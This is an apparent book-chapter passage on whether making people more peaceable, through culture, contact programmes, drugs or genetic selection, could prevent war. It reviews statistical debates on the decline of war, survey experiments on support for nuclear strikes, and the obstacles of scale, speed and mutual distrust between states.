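This is only weak evidence that dispositions matter more than institutions. The sample is small enough to hide real differences, and many of the cases are small tribes, whereas common institutions may matter mainly in large societies. The score for norms is also hard to separate from the outcome, because a long record of not fighting one's neighbours is evidence of both. The list also includes Switzerland, Italy and the United States since 1865, all unions under one government, which support the case for world government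 at least as much. The United States qualifies only because the count starts after the Civil War.

A peace system can also be violent towards outsiders. The Iroquois tribes of North America ended their wars with one another by forming a confederacy, then destroyed the neighbouring Huron confederacy in the 1640s.

The scores cannot show what started a peace, but the better-known histories suggest some causes. Fry and colleagues think that fear of a common enemy often pushed societies together, and that shared identity grew slowly afterwards. Trade also usually flourished only after the peace began, though the European Union is the main exception. This supports both Niebuhr's point about common enemies and the federalists' point about common institutions.

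### War, duelling and slavery

The American political scientist John Mueller argued in *Retreat from Doomsday* (1989) that attitudes to war have changed across the developed world, and that war between developed countries is disappearing as duelling and slavery did. In 1804 the American vice-president, Aaron Burr, killed the former treasury secretary Alexander Hamilton in a duel. A few generations later, a politician who challenged a rival to a duel would have looked ridiculous. Slavery was still profitable when the British turned against it. Mueller concluded that people can abandon an ancient institution because they come to find it repulsive or absurd, without any change in human nature.

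Mueller thought that the First World War had started this process for war. Many respected Europeans praised war as noble and invigorating before 1914, but few did after 1918. One objection is that an even worse war followed. Mueller held that hardly anyone in Europe wanted that war except Hitler, who was unusually determined and skilful. If so, one leader can cause a war despite a widespread change in attitudes.

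Changing attitudes helped end duelling and slavery, but governments could enforce the change, and states cannot count on a higher authority to do the same for war. Gentlemen who gave up duelling could still take a quarrel to court. The British navy spent decades intercepting slave ships, and slavery in the United States ended through a civil war. States also have more to lose by refusing to fight, since they may lose territory, while a gentleman who refused a duel might lose his reputation.

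The psychologist Steven Pinker gathered far more data in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He argued that almost every kind of violence has declined, though unevenly. Murder rates in Western Europe have fallen to between a tenth and a fiftieth of their late medieval level, and governments have abolished slavery and judicial torture. He also emphasised the "long peace", the absence of direct war between great powers since the mid-twentieth century. According to *Resources*, a 2011 news summary, annual battle deaths worldwide had fallen more than 90 per cent since the late 1940s.

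Pinker named five main causes of the decline in violence: trade, states that monopolise force, the growing influence of women, wider sympathy for strangers, and the spread of reasoning. Only the last two are mainly changes in how people think and feel, so he attributed only part of the decline to softer attitudes.

Some of his comparisons depend on dividing deaths by the world's population. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed about 13 million people on a middle estimate, or 5.4 per cent of humanity. The Second World War killed far more people, about 73 million, but a smaller share of humanity, 3.2 per cent. The rebellion's death toll is also very uncertain, because it rests partly on a fall in the number of people in tax records, which may mean only that fewer officials were left to count them.

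### How long a peace has to last

The main statistical objection is that peace since 1945 could be luck. Pasquale Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed at least 3,000 people. A few enormous wars account for much of the killing, so a quiet period is weak evidence that the danger has fallen. Wars that killed at least 5 million people were on average 93 years apart, and the gaps varied widely. If such wars occur at random at that rate, the chance of none in any sixty-year period is about 52 per cent.

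The historical average also understates how deadly war can be, because the worst possible war has probably not happened yet. Cirillo and Taleb estimated a true average of about 37 million deaths for large conflicts, scaled to today's population, compared with about 18 million in the records. These estimates held up when they removed some conflicts or varied the death tolls.

They concluded that the data neither support nor refute a change in the risk of war. Elsewhere in the paper they write that humanity has been "as violent as usual" for 500 years. That does not follow from their result, because failing to detect a decline is only weak evidence that there was none when the test could easily miss one.

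In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the American computer scientist Aaron Clauset looked only at the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. He counted a war as large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the deadliest quarter.

| Period | Large wars | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 (part of the period above) | 10 | 2.7 years |
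| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Large wars became half as frequent after 1939, but this could have happened by chance. Clauset simulated many histories in which the risk never changed, keeping the actual dates on which wars began and drawing the size of each war at random from the historical record. In 62 per cent of these histories, there was a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as 1940–2003.

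War sizes vary so much that long periods without a very large war are normal. Clauset illustrates this by imagining that Americans' heights varied the way war sizes do, with the average unchanged. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone walking down a line of them would pass many tiny people before meeting a giant, just as many small wars can occur before a very large one.

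The 62 per cent figure slightly favours the sceptics, because it covers a peaceful stretch at any point in the record, whereas Pinker and Mueller had reasons to look at the period after the Second World War in particular. At the average rate for the whole record, about one large war every 7.5 years, the chance of five or fewer in a 64-year period chosen in advance is about 15 per cent. This suggests a decline more strongly, but it is still well above the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

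Clauset calculated that the pattern would have to continue for about another century after 2003 to meet that standard. Even with no large wars at all, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. Russia's war in Ukraine has since passed his threshold for a large war several times over. He accepts that how often wars begin may have changed in 1945, but argues that any such change cannot have been dramatic.

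The absence of a war the size of the Second World War since 1945 is weak evidence that war has declined. Clauset's model implies about one such war every 161 years. At that rate, the chance of none in eighty years is about 61 per cent. If that rate had halved in 1945, the chance would be about 78 per cent. Eighty years without such a war is therefore more likely than not in either case.

Other methods have given different answers. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) cites studies that found a possible change in the pattern of wars around 1950 or 1965, and one that also suggested the 1830s, 1910 and 1994. The range of dates suggests that the answer depends heavily on the method and on which wars a researcher includes.

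The American political scientist Bear Braumoeller avoided some of these difficulties in *Only the Dead* (2019) by studying how often states start conflicts. Conflicts are much more common than enormous wars, so a trend in their number should be easier to see. He compared the number of times states used force against each other with the number of pairs of states that could realistically have fought. Counting every possible pair would be misleading, because an increase from 50 states to 193 raises the number of pairs from 1,225 to 18,528, and the rate of war per pair would fall sharply even if the number of wars stayed the same.

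Braumoeller found no steady decline in war. States started conflicts more readily during the Cold War than in much of the nineteenth century, and the rate fell only after the Cold War ended. He also did not find that wars, once started, had become less likely to grow into very deadly ones. He thought that international orders explained more of the pattern than a general change in attitudes. States within the same order, such as the Western alliance, fought each other less, but rival orders came into conflict.

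Pinker answered an earlier version of Taleb's criticism in 2012. He said he had never claimed that a great war was impossible or that the long peace must continue, and that his book had explained how unevenly deaths are spread among wars. His argument also covered murder, torture and slavery, in which no single event can outweigh centuries of records, so the long fall in the murder rate is not luck.

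This is a good defence of Pinker's claim that societies have become less violent internally, but it leaves his claim about war uncertain. His best evidence on war is that the great powers, which fought one another during most years of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, have not done so directly since the Korean War ended in 1953. Clauset's count begins in 1823 and does not distinguish wars between great powers from others, so it does not fully test whether great-power war has declined. The record number of armed conflicts in 2025 is a reason not to extend Pinker's claim to war in general.

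### What else changed after 1945

Even if the danger of great-power war has fallen, softer attitudes to violence may not be the reason. Nuclear weapons appeared in 1945, and over the following decades trade grew, democracy spread and the United States stationed troops in Western Europe and East Asia. The effects of these changes are hard to separate because they overlapped and nobody can observe the same period without nuclear weapons.

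Comparing pairs of countries helps a little. Norway and Sweden have never had nuclear weapons, and their peace began long before such weapons existed, so nuclear deterrence cannot explain why war between them became unthinkable. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided war even though they distrusted each other throughout, so friendly feeling was not the reason. Mueller considered nuclear weapons largely irrelevant because the memory of the Second World War was deterrent enough. But his argument relies on fear of the consequences, which people can feel without finding war repulsive.

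Gat attributes most of the decline in war to prosperity. He argues that peace has become more rewarding, because people in modern economies can gain more by working and trading than by conquest, while war is no more damaging than it used to be. He observes that countries with a non-oil income above $20,000 a head no longer fight each other or have civil wars. If he is right, people prefer peace because they gain more from it, and a long depression could weaken that preference. But most of these rich countries are also democracies and many are allied with the United States, so his observation does not establish prosperity as the cause either.

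Trade alone is not a dependable substitute. Some researchers expected a state to hesitate before attacking a country if it depended on that country's allies for trade. This *extended dependence* does seem to reduce military disputes short of war, but *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* re-examined the evidence and found no significant effect on war.

A long peace may also change attitudes to war. People who have grown up in one may come to find war abhorrent because they have no experience of it as a normal part of politics. *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia* notes, in discussing peace systems, that the features that accompany peace are correlates whose causal order is unresolved. Peaceable attitudes could still help to preserve a peace that something else began, though how much they would help depends on how well they hold up in a crisis.

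### Would people approve of a nuclear strike?

Surveys about nuclear weapons offer a test of this, because many scholars think a moral taboo has helped prevent the use of these weapons since 1945. American attitudes appear to have softened greatly. In a poll taken shortly after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, about 54 per cent of Americans approved of using the two bombs as the government had done, and another 23 per cent wished it had quickly used many more. When the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino repeated the question in 2015, the figures were about 29 and 3 per cent.

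People judge a past war differently from one in which their own side is losing soldiers. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in a laboratory in Syria, and that the United States could destroy the laboratory with conventional or nuclear weapons. The researchers randomly varied each kind of attack's chance of success, so that differences in the answers would come from the weapons' effectiveness.

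In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino gave survey respondents a choice closer to the one in 1945. In the scenario, Iran has attacked an American warship and the United States has invaded. The invasion has stalled, and marching on to Tehran would kill another 20,000 American soldiers. The president could instead drop a nuclear bomb on Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, to shock the Iranian government into surrender. Some respondents read that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, and others read that it would kill 2 million. Another group could choose a negotiated peace instead of the march on Tehran.

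| Study | Choice | Preferred the nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|
| Press, Sagan and Valentino | Nuclear and conventional attacks each 90% likely to succeed | about 19% |
| | Nuclear 90%, conventional 70% | about 39% |
| | Nuclear 90%, conventional 45% | about 51% |
| Sagan and Valentino | Kill 100,000 civilians or lose 20,000 soldiers | about 56% |
| | Kill 2 million civilians or lose 20,000 soldiers | about 48% |
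| | Kill 100,000 civilians or negotiate | about 40% |

In the Syrian scenario, most people avoided nuclear weapons when conventional ones worked equally well, so they had some aversion to nuclear weapons. But about half would use them for a large military advantage. Press and his colleagues found that opponents of a nuclear strike worried mainly that it would set a precedent for other countries. That concern is about consequences, whereas a taboo would rule out a strike whatever it achieved.

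In the Iranian scenario, nearly half of respondents would kill 100 foreign civilians to save one of their own soldiers. About 60 per cent said they would approve if the president ordered the strike, whether it killed 100,000 people or 2 million. So some people who would not have chosen the strike themselves would support it once the president had.

Later studies found similar results in other scenarios and countries. In 2019 Alida Haworth, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans about a preventive attack on North Korea. Most did not want to attack, but about a third preferred to strike, and support for a nuclear attack hardly fell when expected North Korean deaths rose from 15,000 to 1.1 million. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022) ran experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel and found substantial support for nuclear use in all four.

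The wording of a survey can reduce this support. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells (2021) found that fewer Americans backed a nuclear strike after reading a vivid account of what it would do to the victims. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery (2020) repeated the Iranian experiment with questions about ethics and the laws of war. Most Americans said that deliberately attacking civilians was wrong, and support for the bombing fell when they had to think about the law first. People seem to really object to killing civilians, but set that objection aside when a question emphasises the danger to their own soldiers, as governments usually do in a war.

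All these scenarios are artificial. Respondents have a minute or two to decide, know that nobody will die, and must accept that the bomb will work as promised. With real lives at stake, they might be more careful or more vengeful. The experiments are better evidence about how easily support shifts than about how many people would back a real strike.

### What publics feel and what leaders decide

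Leaders have sometimes been more restrained than their citizens. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman barred further atomic attacks without a new order from him. His commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly studied records of war games that American officials and officers played during the Cold War. The players were mostly reluctant to use nuclear weapons, partly for moral reasons and partly because they feared escalation and damage to their country's reputation.

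In other cases, leaders have gone to war against their citizens' wishes. In early 2003 about nine in ten Spaniards opposed an invasion of Iraq, but their government supported it and sent troops after the fall of Baghdad. Voters could not remove that government until the following year.

Attitudes can still affect war without controlling each decision. A public that hates war may elect more cautious leaders, refuse to serve or make a long campaign impossible to sustain. These pressures work best against wars that need many soldiers and last for years, and they work only where governments have to respond to the public. They are weakest against a nuclear strike, which takes minutes and needs few people. In the United States, the president can order one without asking Congress or the public.

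## Can human dispositions be changed on purpose, and fast enough?

Attitudes to slavery and duelling took generations to change, and no one directed the change. Preventing a war fought with new weapons by changing people's dispositions would take a deliberate change of that size before the weapons spread. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu doubt that teaching and persuasion can achieve this in time, and argue that researchers should also look for biological ways to make people more moral.

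### The case for biological means

Savulescu and Persson (2012) argue in *Moral Enhancement*, an article drawn from the book, that morality evolved while people lived in groups of no more than about 150 and had simple tools, as they did for most of human history. They mainly needed to avoid harming their companions. People today therefore feel worse about causing harm than about failing to help, and less guilty about harm they cause as part of a crowd. They care most about the near future and a small circle of family and friends, and they tend to mistrust strangers.

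These feelings suit a village, but technology now lets people do harm far beyond one. Persson and Savulescu (2011) argue in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that it is generally easier to harm than to help. A life depends on many conditions, and removing any one of them ends it. Anyone with a car could kill several people today by driving into a crowd, but most drivers never get the chance to save as many. The World Health Organization (WHO) needed a ten-year programme covering every country to eradicate smallpox, while a coordinated release of the virus could start a global epidemic much faster.

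In the mid-twentieth century, only a few states could cause global destruction. Persson and Savulescu expect that perhaps millions of people will be able to do so this century, through biological weapons, artificial intelligence or other technologies. Like Huemer, they think a population of billions is bound to include a few people who would want to. The worst outcome, which they call "Ultimate Harm", is the permanent end of worthwhile life on Earth. Nobody can do as much good, because no single act can guarantee that life will continue forever.

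Some advocates of moral enhancement think moral education has achieved little since the time of Confucius, Buddha and Socrates, at least compared with advances in technology. In their view, people often know what is right but lack the motivation to do it, so they need more altruism and a stronger sense of justice. Identical twins tend to resemble each other in these traits, which suggests that the traits have a biological basis. Drugs or genetic selection might therefore strengthen them, alongside education.

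Savulescu and Persson don't expect democracy to make up for weak motives. If each voter has a 51 per cent chance of being right and voters make their mistakes independently, a large electorate will almost certainly choose correctly. But if a bias towards the near future lowers each voter's chance to 49 per cent, the majority in an electorate of about 10,000 has only about a 2 per cent chance of being right, and the chance falls further as the electorate grows.

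The British philosopher John Harris, in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, calls the two authors pessimistic "to the point of paranoia" and argues that moral enhancement must consist largely of better thinking. They reply that better thinking won't help people who already know what is right and fail to do it, and that researchers can pursue both kinds of enhancement at once. (Harris also fears for human freedom, which is a separate question.)

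Persson and Savulescu write that techniques of moral bioenhancement "are not imminent" and may take too long to develop. Their article on the book adds that the research is not guaranteed to succeed. They claim only that such enhancement is possible in theory and that the danger is serious enough to justify looking for it. *The duty to be morally enhanced* (Persson and Savulescu, 2017) limits that duty to means that are safe and cost-effective. This case for research is hard to refute, but it gives little reason to expect that bioenhancement will prevent a war.

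The step about education is the weakest in the argument. British campaigners set up a committee against the slave trade in 1787, and Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire 46 years later. That was slow by the standards of modern technology, but it shows that an organised campaign, backed by law, can help change a moral attitude within a lifetime. Experiments are needed to find out whether anyone can produce such a change reliably.

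### Programmes to reduce prejudice

Most of the relevant experiments test ways to reduce prejudice rather than support for war. They still bear on peace, because hatred between two sides can make them fight even if they dislike violence.

*Prejudice Reduction* (Paluck, Porat and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 418 experiments from 2007 to 2019. The average programme reduced prejudice by 0.36 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ). A change of that size would raise someone's rating of their feelings towards Black people from 40 to about 48 on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

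That average is probably too high. The smallest fifth of the studies found an effect of 0.61, while the largest fifth found 0.19, about four points on the same scale. Small studies need large effects to reach statistical significance, and journals prefer significant results, so small studies that found little may have gone unpublished. When Paluck and colleagues extended the trend to an imaginary study of unlimited size, the effect almost disappeared.

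The experiments also provide little evidence about lasting changes in behaviour. About three-quarters tested quick and inexpensive treatments, such as asking people to imagine a pleasant conversation with a stranger from another group. Nearly two-thirds studied the prejudices of college students, and only 7 per cent of the outcomes measured were behavioural. One well-known study of imagined contact found an effect of 0.86, but a large replication project found 0.10. Films, songs and stories did better, with an average effect of 0.38 in the five larger studies, but few entertainment studies checked whether the effect lasted.

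In 1954 the American psychologist Gordon Allport suggested that contact between groups reduces prejudice when people meet as equals, cooperate, share a goal and have the support of the authorities. A 2006 review of 515 studies seemed to confirm that contact reduces prejudice, but 95 per cent of those studies did not assign contact at random, so the results may partly reflect tolerant people seeking out contact.

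*The contact hypothesis re-evaluated* (Paluck, Green and Green, 2019) found only 27 experiments that randomly assigned contact between groups and measured its effects at least a day later. Contact reduced prejudice in 24 of them, and the average effect was 0.39 standard deviations. However, larger studies found smaller effects, and none of the experiments tested interracial contact among people over 25, the age group that runs governments and armies.

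More recent evidence is less encouraging. In *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, Lowe (2025) reviewed 41 experiments covering 39,623 people in 23 countries. The researchers had all publicly stated in advance what they would measure, which makes disappointing results harder to hide. Contact alone had an average effect of 0.08, enough to raise the share of people who give a tolerant answer from 50 to 54 per cent. Programmes that combined contact with something else, such as job training, had an effect of 0.13. Programmes that met all four of Allport's conditions in person did no better.

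These results may be weak partly because the programmes were so limited. The median programme in Lowe's review involved one hour of contact, and in half of the programmes each participant met only one person from the other group. Longer programmes might achieve more, but they are rare and harder to offer to millions of people.

A rough calculation shows what such effects might mean for war. In the Iran survey, about 48 per cent of Americans preferred killing 2 million civilians to losing 20,000 soldiers. The last column assumes that willingness to support such a strike follows a bell curve, and that a programme reduces it by as many standard deviations as it reduces prejudice. No one has shown that a programme would do this, so the column is only an illustration.

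| Change in attitude | Size in standard deviations | Would still prefer the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Contact experiments in Lowe's review | 0.08 | about 45% |
| Larger experiments reviewed by Paluck and colleagues | 0.19 | about 41% |
| All experiments reviewed by Paluck and colleagues | 0.36 | about 34% |
| Americans' feelings towards gay people, 1984–2016 | 1.09 | about 13% |

The last row comes from Paluck and colleagues, who use it for comparison. On the scale from cold to warm, Americans' average rating of gay people rose from 31 to 61 in 32 years. So attitudes can change a great deal within one generation, and Persson and Savulescu seem too pessimistic about culture. But activism, television, court rulings and millions of personal conversations all contributed to that change, and nobody has turned them into a programme that would work on another prejudice in another country.

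### A football league in Iraq

One of the best tests of contact between groups after a war took place in northern Iraq, where the Islamic State had driven about 100,000 Christians from their homes in 2014. Many of them believed their Muslim neighbours had helped. Mousa (2020), in *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, recruited 42 amateur Christian football teams and gave each three extra players for a two-month league. A random draw decided whether the newcomers were Muslims or fellow Christians. The results cover between 183 and 459 Christian players, depending on the outcome measured.

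| Behaviour of Christians with Muslim teammates, compared with the others | Difference |
|---|---|
| Would join a mixed team next season | 13 percentage points more likely |
| Voted to give a sportsmanship award to a Muslim from another team | 26 percentage points more likely |
| Trained with Muslims six months later | 49 percentage points more likely |
| Used a voucher for a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul | No detectable difference |
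| Attended a mixed social evening | No detectable difference |

The gains within football were large and lasted at least six months. They went beyond old teammates staying together, since 15 per cent of the mixed teams recruited more Muslims. But the players did not become more comfortable with Muslim neighbours or less likely to blame Muslim civilians for what Christians had suffered. Their agreement that Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions are arbitrary did rise, by 0.43 standard deviations, so abstract beliefs seem easier to change than feelings about neighbours.

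Some of the contrast may arise because the drive to Mosul took 40 minutes and could be frightening. Even so, the trial had advantages that a national programme would lack. All the Muslim players had also fled the Islamic State, they made up only about a quarter of each mixed team, and local Christian leaders supported the league. In an exploratory analysis, Mousa found that players on mixed teams that reached the final were more tolerant of Muslim strangers, but a programme could not give every team that success.

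In 2018, Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren reported similar limits in northern Nigeria, where young Christian and Muslim men took computer classes for 16 weeks, some in mixed classes and some in single-religion ones. Paluck, Green and Green note that the mixed classes did not reduce prejudice. Men in mixed classes discriminated less than men in single-religion classes, but only because the single-religion classes had made men discriminate more.

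Friendly relations that don't extend beyond a team or a classroom offer little protection against war, because wars begin between strangers. Bosnia had far more contact between ethnic groups than any experiment could arrange. About one in eight marriages crossed ethnic lines in the 1980s, but the country still went to war in 1992. Contact may have saved many individuals from their neighbours' hostility, but it did not stop leaders and armed groups from dividing the country.

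More hopefully, the same experiments showed that a year-long radio drama about reconciliation in Rwanda changed what listeners thought their society expected of them, and some of their behaviour, but did little to change their private beliefs. It may therefore be enough for reformers to convince people that others will disapprove of violence, without first changing how they feel about it. However, that conviction could vanish quickly if a government began to praise violence.

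### Drugs that change moral choices

Citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the effect of the brain chemical serotonin, is one of the most studied candidates for a moral drug. In a 2010 experiment, the neuroscientist Molly Crockett and her colleagues asked volunteers about dilemmas such as whether to kill one innocent person to save five. Volunteers were more likely to call the killing wrong after taking citalopram. They also accepted more unfair offers in a bargaining game where refusing an offer punishes a greedy partner. The drug seemed to make people less willing to harm anyone, even someone who treated them unfairly. Persson and Savulescu want people to have both more altruism and a stronger sense of justice, but the two seemed to conflict in this experiment.

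*Normal Human Variation* warns against reading too much into this experiment. The dilemmas were hypothetical and the victims innocent, so the results don't show that the drug would stop a passenger from tackling a hijacker.

Crockett's group later tested choices with real consequences. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (2015), volunteers could earn more money by accepting a larger number of painful electric shocks for themselves or for a stranger. The citalopram comparison involved 89 people. According to University College London's announcement, those on placebo gave up about 44p to spare the stranger one shock, and those on citalopram gave up about 73p. The statistics imply an effect of about half a standard deviation, much larger than the effect of contact in Lowe's review.

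This is still a small study of a single dose. With 89 people, it could easily miss a true effect half that size, and small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it, as the prejudice experiments show. Citalopram also raised the amount people gave up to spare themselves a shock, from about 35p to 60p. It may therefore make people avoid unpleasant things in general without making them care more about others. This fits a hypothesis in *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (2013) that serotonin helps people hold back when they expect something unpleasant.

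A drug with that effect might discourage a leader from starting a war for gain. It might do less in a case like the earlier example of shifting power, where a state attacks because it expects to lose more by waiting.

Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding, once looked more promising because it seemed to increase trust. *Economic games and social neuroscience methods can help elucidate the psychology of parochial altruism* summarises three experiments in which the psychologist Carsten De Dreu and his colleagues gave men a nasal spray of oxytocin or placebo and had them play games for money. Oxytocin made the men more trusting and generous towards their own group, but neither friendlier nor more hostile towards the other group.

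In De Dreu, Shalvi and colleagues' *Oxytocin Motivates Non-Cooperation in Intergroup Conflict to Protect Vulnerable In-Group Members* (2012), men played a game in which a rival group could hurt theirs. Oxytocin made them less cooperative with the rivals when their teammates had more to lose. People may strike first to protect their own side, so oxytocin might make the security dilemma worse. *Oxytocin has 'tend-and-defend' functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates*, a 2022 review, reports that Dutch volunteers liked their compatriots more after taking oxytocin, while their feelings about foreigners such as Germans did not change, so the gap between the two widened.

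Other results point the opposite way. *Oxytocin increases liking for a country's people and national flag* (2014) cites one study in which oxytocin increased empathy for outsiders in pain, and another in which it increased cooperation with both insiders and outsiders when the groups were not competing. In *Endogenous Oxytocin Release Eliminates In-Group Bias in Monetary Transfers With Perspective-Taking* (2018), favouritism disappeared when people whose bodies released oxytocin also imagined the other person's point of view. *Intranasal oxytocin interacts with testosterone reactivity to modulate parochial altruism* (Cherki, Winter and colleagues, 2024) links the effect to how a person's testosterone responds. A treatment whose effects depend so much on the person and the situation would be hard to use on a whole population.

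Oxytocin may not increase trust. In the original 2005 experiment, 13 of 29 men who took oxytocin trusted a stranger with all their money, compared with 6 of 29 on placebo. In 2020 Carolyn Declerck and colleagues, including Ernst Fehr from the original team, repeated the experiment with 677 men and found no effect under the original conditions. A Belgian laboratory had reviewed its own oxytocin research in 2016 and found an average effect close to zero across eight studies with 453 people, although some of the early results had looked impressive.

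Psychedelic drugs are a newer candidate for changing human dispositions. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* (2025) outlines a plan to review the ethical arguments for and against using them, but does not test whether they work. No study has yet shown that a drug reduces anyone's support for war.

### Reaching eight billion people

Changing the dispositions of the leaders and senior officers of the nine nuclear-armed states, perhaps a thousand people, might be enough to make a deliberate nuclear attack less likely. Doctors could treat that many people in a week, but these are the people most able to refuse. A reform meant to protect against weapons that a single person could make would have to reach almost everyone.

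Schools could deliver a programme on that scale. Giving everyone in the world a ten-hour course in groups of twenty would take about 4 billion hours of teaching, or one year's work for 2.7 million full-time teachers, about 3 per cent of the world's total. The obstacle is that no existing course works well enough to be worth giving to 8 billion people.

A daily pill for everyone would not be impossibly expensive. At 5 cents each, the roughly 3 trillion pills needed each year would cost $150 billion, about as much as the International Peace Force that Lopez-Claros and colleagues propose. Getting people to take them would be harder. The WHO has estimated that in rich countries only about half of patients with long-term illnesses take their medicine as prescribed, even though their own health is at stake. If half the population took a drug with an effect of 0.5 standard deviations, the population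 average would move by only 0.25 standard deviations.

A single treatment would be easier to deliver. Mass vaccination against COVID-19 began in December 2020, and a year later more than half of the world's people had received at least one dose, though fewer than one in ten had in low-income countries. But vaccines protect the people who take them, whereas a moral treatment would mostly benefit others, and those who most needed it would want it least.

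The smallpox programme is also a misleading guide to what is possible. In its later years, health workers could stop an outbreak by vaccinating the people around each case. Violence has no equally clear symptom they could use to identify whom to treat in time. The ten-year campaign also began 171 years after the discovery it relied on, Edward Jenner's 1796 test of the first smallpox vaccine.

### Waiting for the next generation

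Genetic selection would be much slower than a drug. Suppose every couple used in vitro fertilisation (IVF), produced ten embryos, and chose the one with the best genetic score for peaceableness. The best of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. But embryos from the same parents differ less than strangers do, and the score only partly predicts how peaceable a child will be. If the score explains a share *s* of the variation in peaceableness between people, the average gain per generation is roughly 1.54 × √(*s*/2) standard deviations.

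The table shows how long it would take to match the change in Americans' feelings towards gay people, which was 1.09 standard deviations. It assumes a generation lasts 28 years and the gains accumulate.

| Share of differences the score explains | Gain per generation | Generations needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11 | 10 | about 280 years |
| 5% | 0.24 | 5 | about 140 years |
| 10% | 0.34 | 4 | about 110 years |

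American culture took 32 years to change. Even the slowest estimate in the table is optimistic, because many couples would have fewer than ten healthy embryos, and geneticists have no reliable score for altruism or a sense of justice. IVF currently accounts for well under 1 per cent of births.

Editing genes directly might achieve more in one generation if scientists knew which genes to change. Some researchers have also proposed growing eggs and sperm from embryonic cells to allow several rounds of selection in a laboratory within a few years. With either method, children would still take just as long to grow up. About 130 million babies are born each year. Even if every baby born from now on were treated, it would take about 43 years for treated people to make up half of some 6.5 billion adults. National leaders are typically about 60, so untreated people would still lead most governments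 until late in the century.

### Why no state wants to go first

Savulescu and Persson describe herdsmen who share a pasture. If they all keep too many cattle, the grass will run out and everyone will starve. But a herdsman who cuts his own herd gains nothing if the others use up the grass he saves, so he will do it only if he trusts enough of them to do the same. They use the example to explain why countries do so little about climate change, and it also applies to their own proposal. Sotala (2012), in *Book review*, notes that states as well as individuals would have to make sacrifices, and that at present they are unlikely to.

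A country that made its people less willing to fight would take a greater risk than a herdsman does, as Waltz's example of the 1930s suggests. It would want proof that its rivals were changing too, but inspectors would struggle to measure how willing a nation's people were to fight. A government could treat its civilians and exempt its soldiers, or hand-pick the citizens for inspectors to test.

Governments that have drugged their soldiers have usually wanted them to fight better. In the spring and summer of 1940, the German army and air force received more than 35 million tablets of methamphetamine and a similar stimulant to keep men awake and confident during the invasion of France. If oxytocin works as De Dreu's experiments suggest, an army might welcome it, because it would make soldiers more loyal to one another but no gentler towards the enemy.

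Savulescu and Persson admit that people with today's moral failings would have to choose and apply any treatments meant to improve morals. A government that funded the research would probably rather make people obedient than just, and it would have little reason to develop a treatment that made its own citizens refuse to fight.

States could change their people's dispositions together, in small steps, with a common authority checking each step. But this would require the trust and enforcement that states lack for disarmament, and dispositions would be harder to check than weapons.

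### The pace of the weapons

New weapons can be developed much faster than any of these reforms. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States used an atomic bomb less than seven years later. The cost of reading a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to under $1,000 about two decades later. In 2018 Canadian researchers described building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by post, at a total cost of about $100,000.

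If AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think it might, one human generation would see 280 years' worth. Faster research might also produce a better drug, which is partly why Persson and Savulescu want to speed it up. But researchers would still have to follow patients for years to learn whether the drug was safe and its effects lasted.

Some dangerous technologies spread slowly. Eighty years after Hiroshima, only nine states have nuclear weapons, because the materials are hard to make and governments have worked to control them. A delay that long would leave time for two cultural changes as large and as fast as the American one, but after a ten-year delay a child born today would still be too young to vote.

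## Would a world of more peaceable people stay at peace?

Suppose researchers find a safe way to make people more peaceable, and it works on nearly everyone before the next dangerous weapon appears. In *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), the philosopher Émile Torres describes two worlds to show how much such a change could matter. In the first, almost everyone can get weapons powerful enough to destroy the world, but everyone is a "peacenik". In the second, there is only one such weapon and a quarter of the population can use it, but everyone is a psychopath. Torres considers the second world more dangerous. That is plausible, but the first world is safe only because everyone in it is peaceable, and a real reform would leave some people who are not.

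### The few who remain

Suppose one person in ten million, or 800 people in a population of 8 billion, would cause a global catastrophe if they could. A reform that changed 99 per cent of them would work far better than any programme researchers have tested, but it would leave eight. If each of the eight had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57 per cent. The world would have about a 1 in 4,600 chance of getting through a decade without one.

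Good policing would improve these odds. The last column of the table shows the results if police stopped 99 per cent of the attempts that would otherwise succeed.

| People who would try | Yearly risk without policing | Yearly risk with policing |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | almost 100% | about 55% |
| 8 | about 57% | about 0.8% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% |

Either the reform or the policing alone leaves a yearly risk above 50 per cent. Together they cut it to 0.8 per cent, though that adds up to about 55 per cent over a century. The numbers are invented, but they support Bostrom's view that changing people's motives could usefully supplement other measures but would give only partial protection by itself. He adds that slightly kinder people might help indirectly, by making societies cooperative enough to accept stronger governance.

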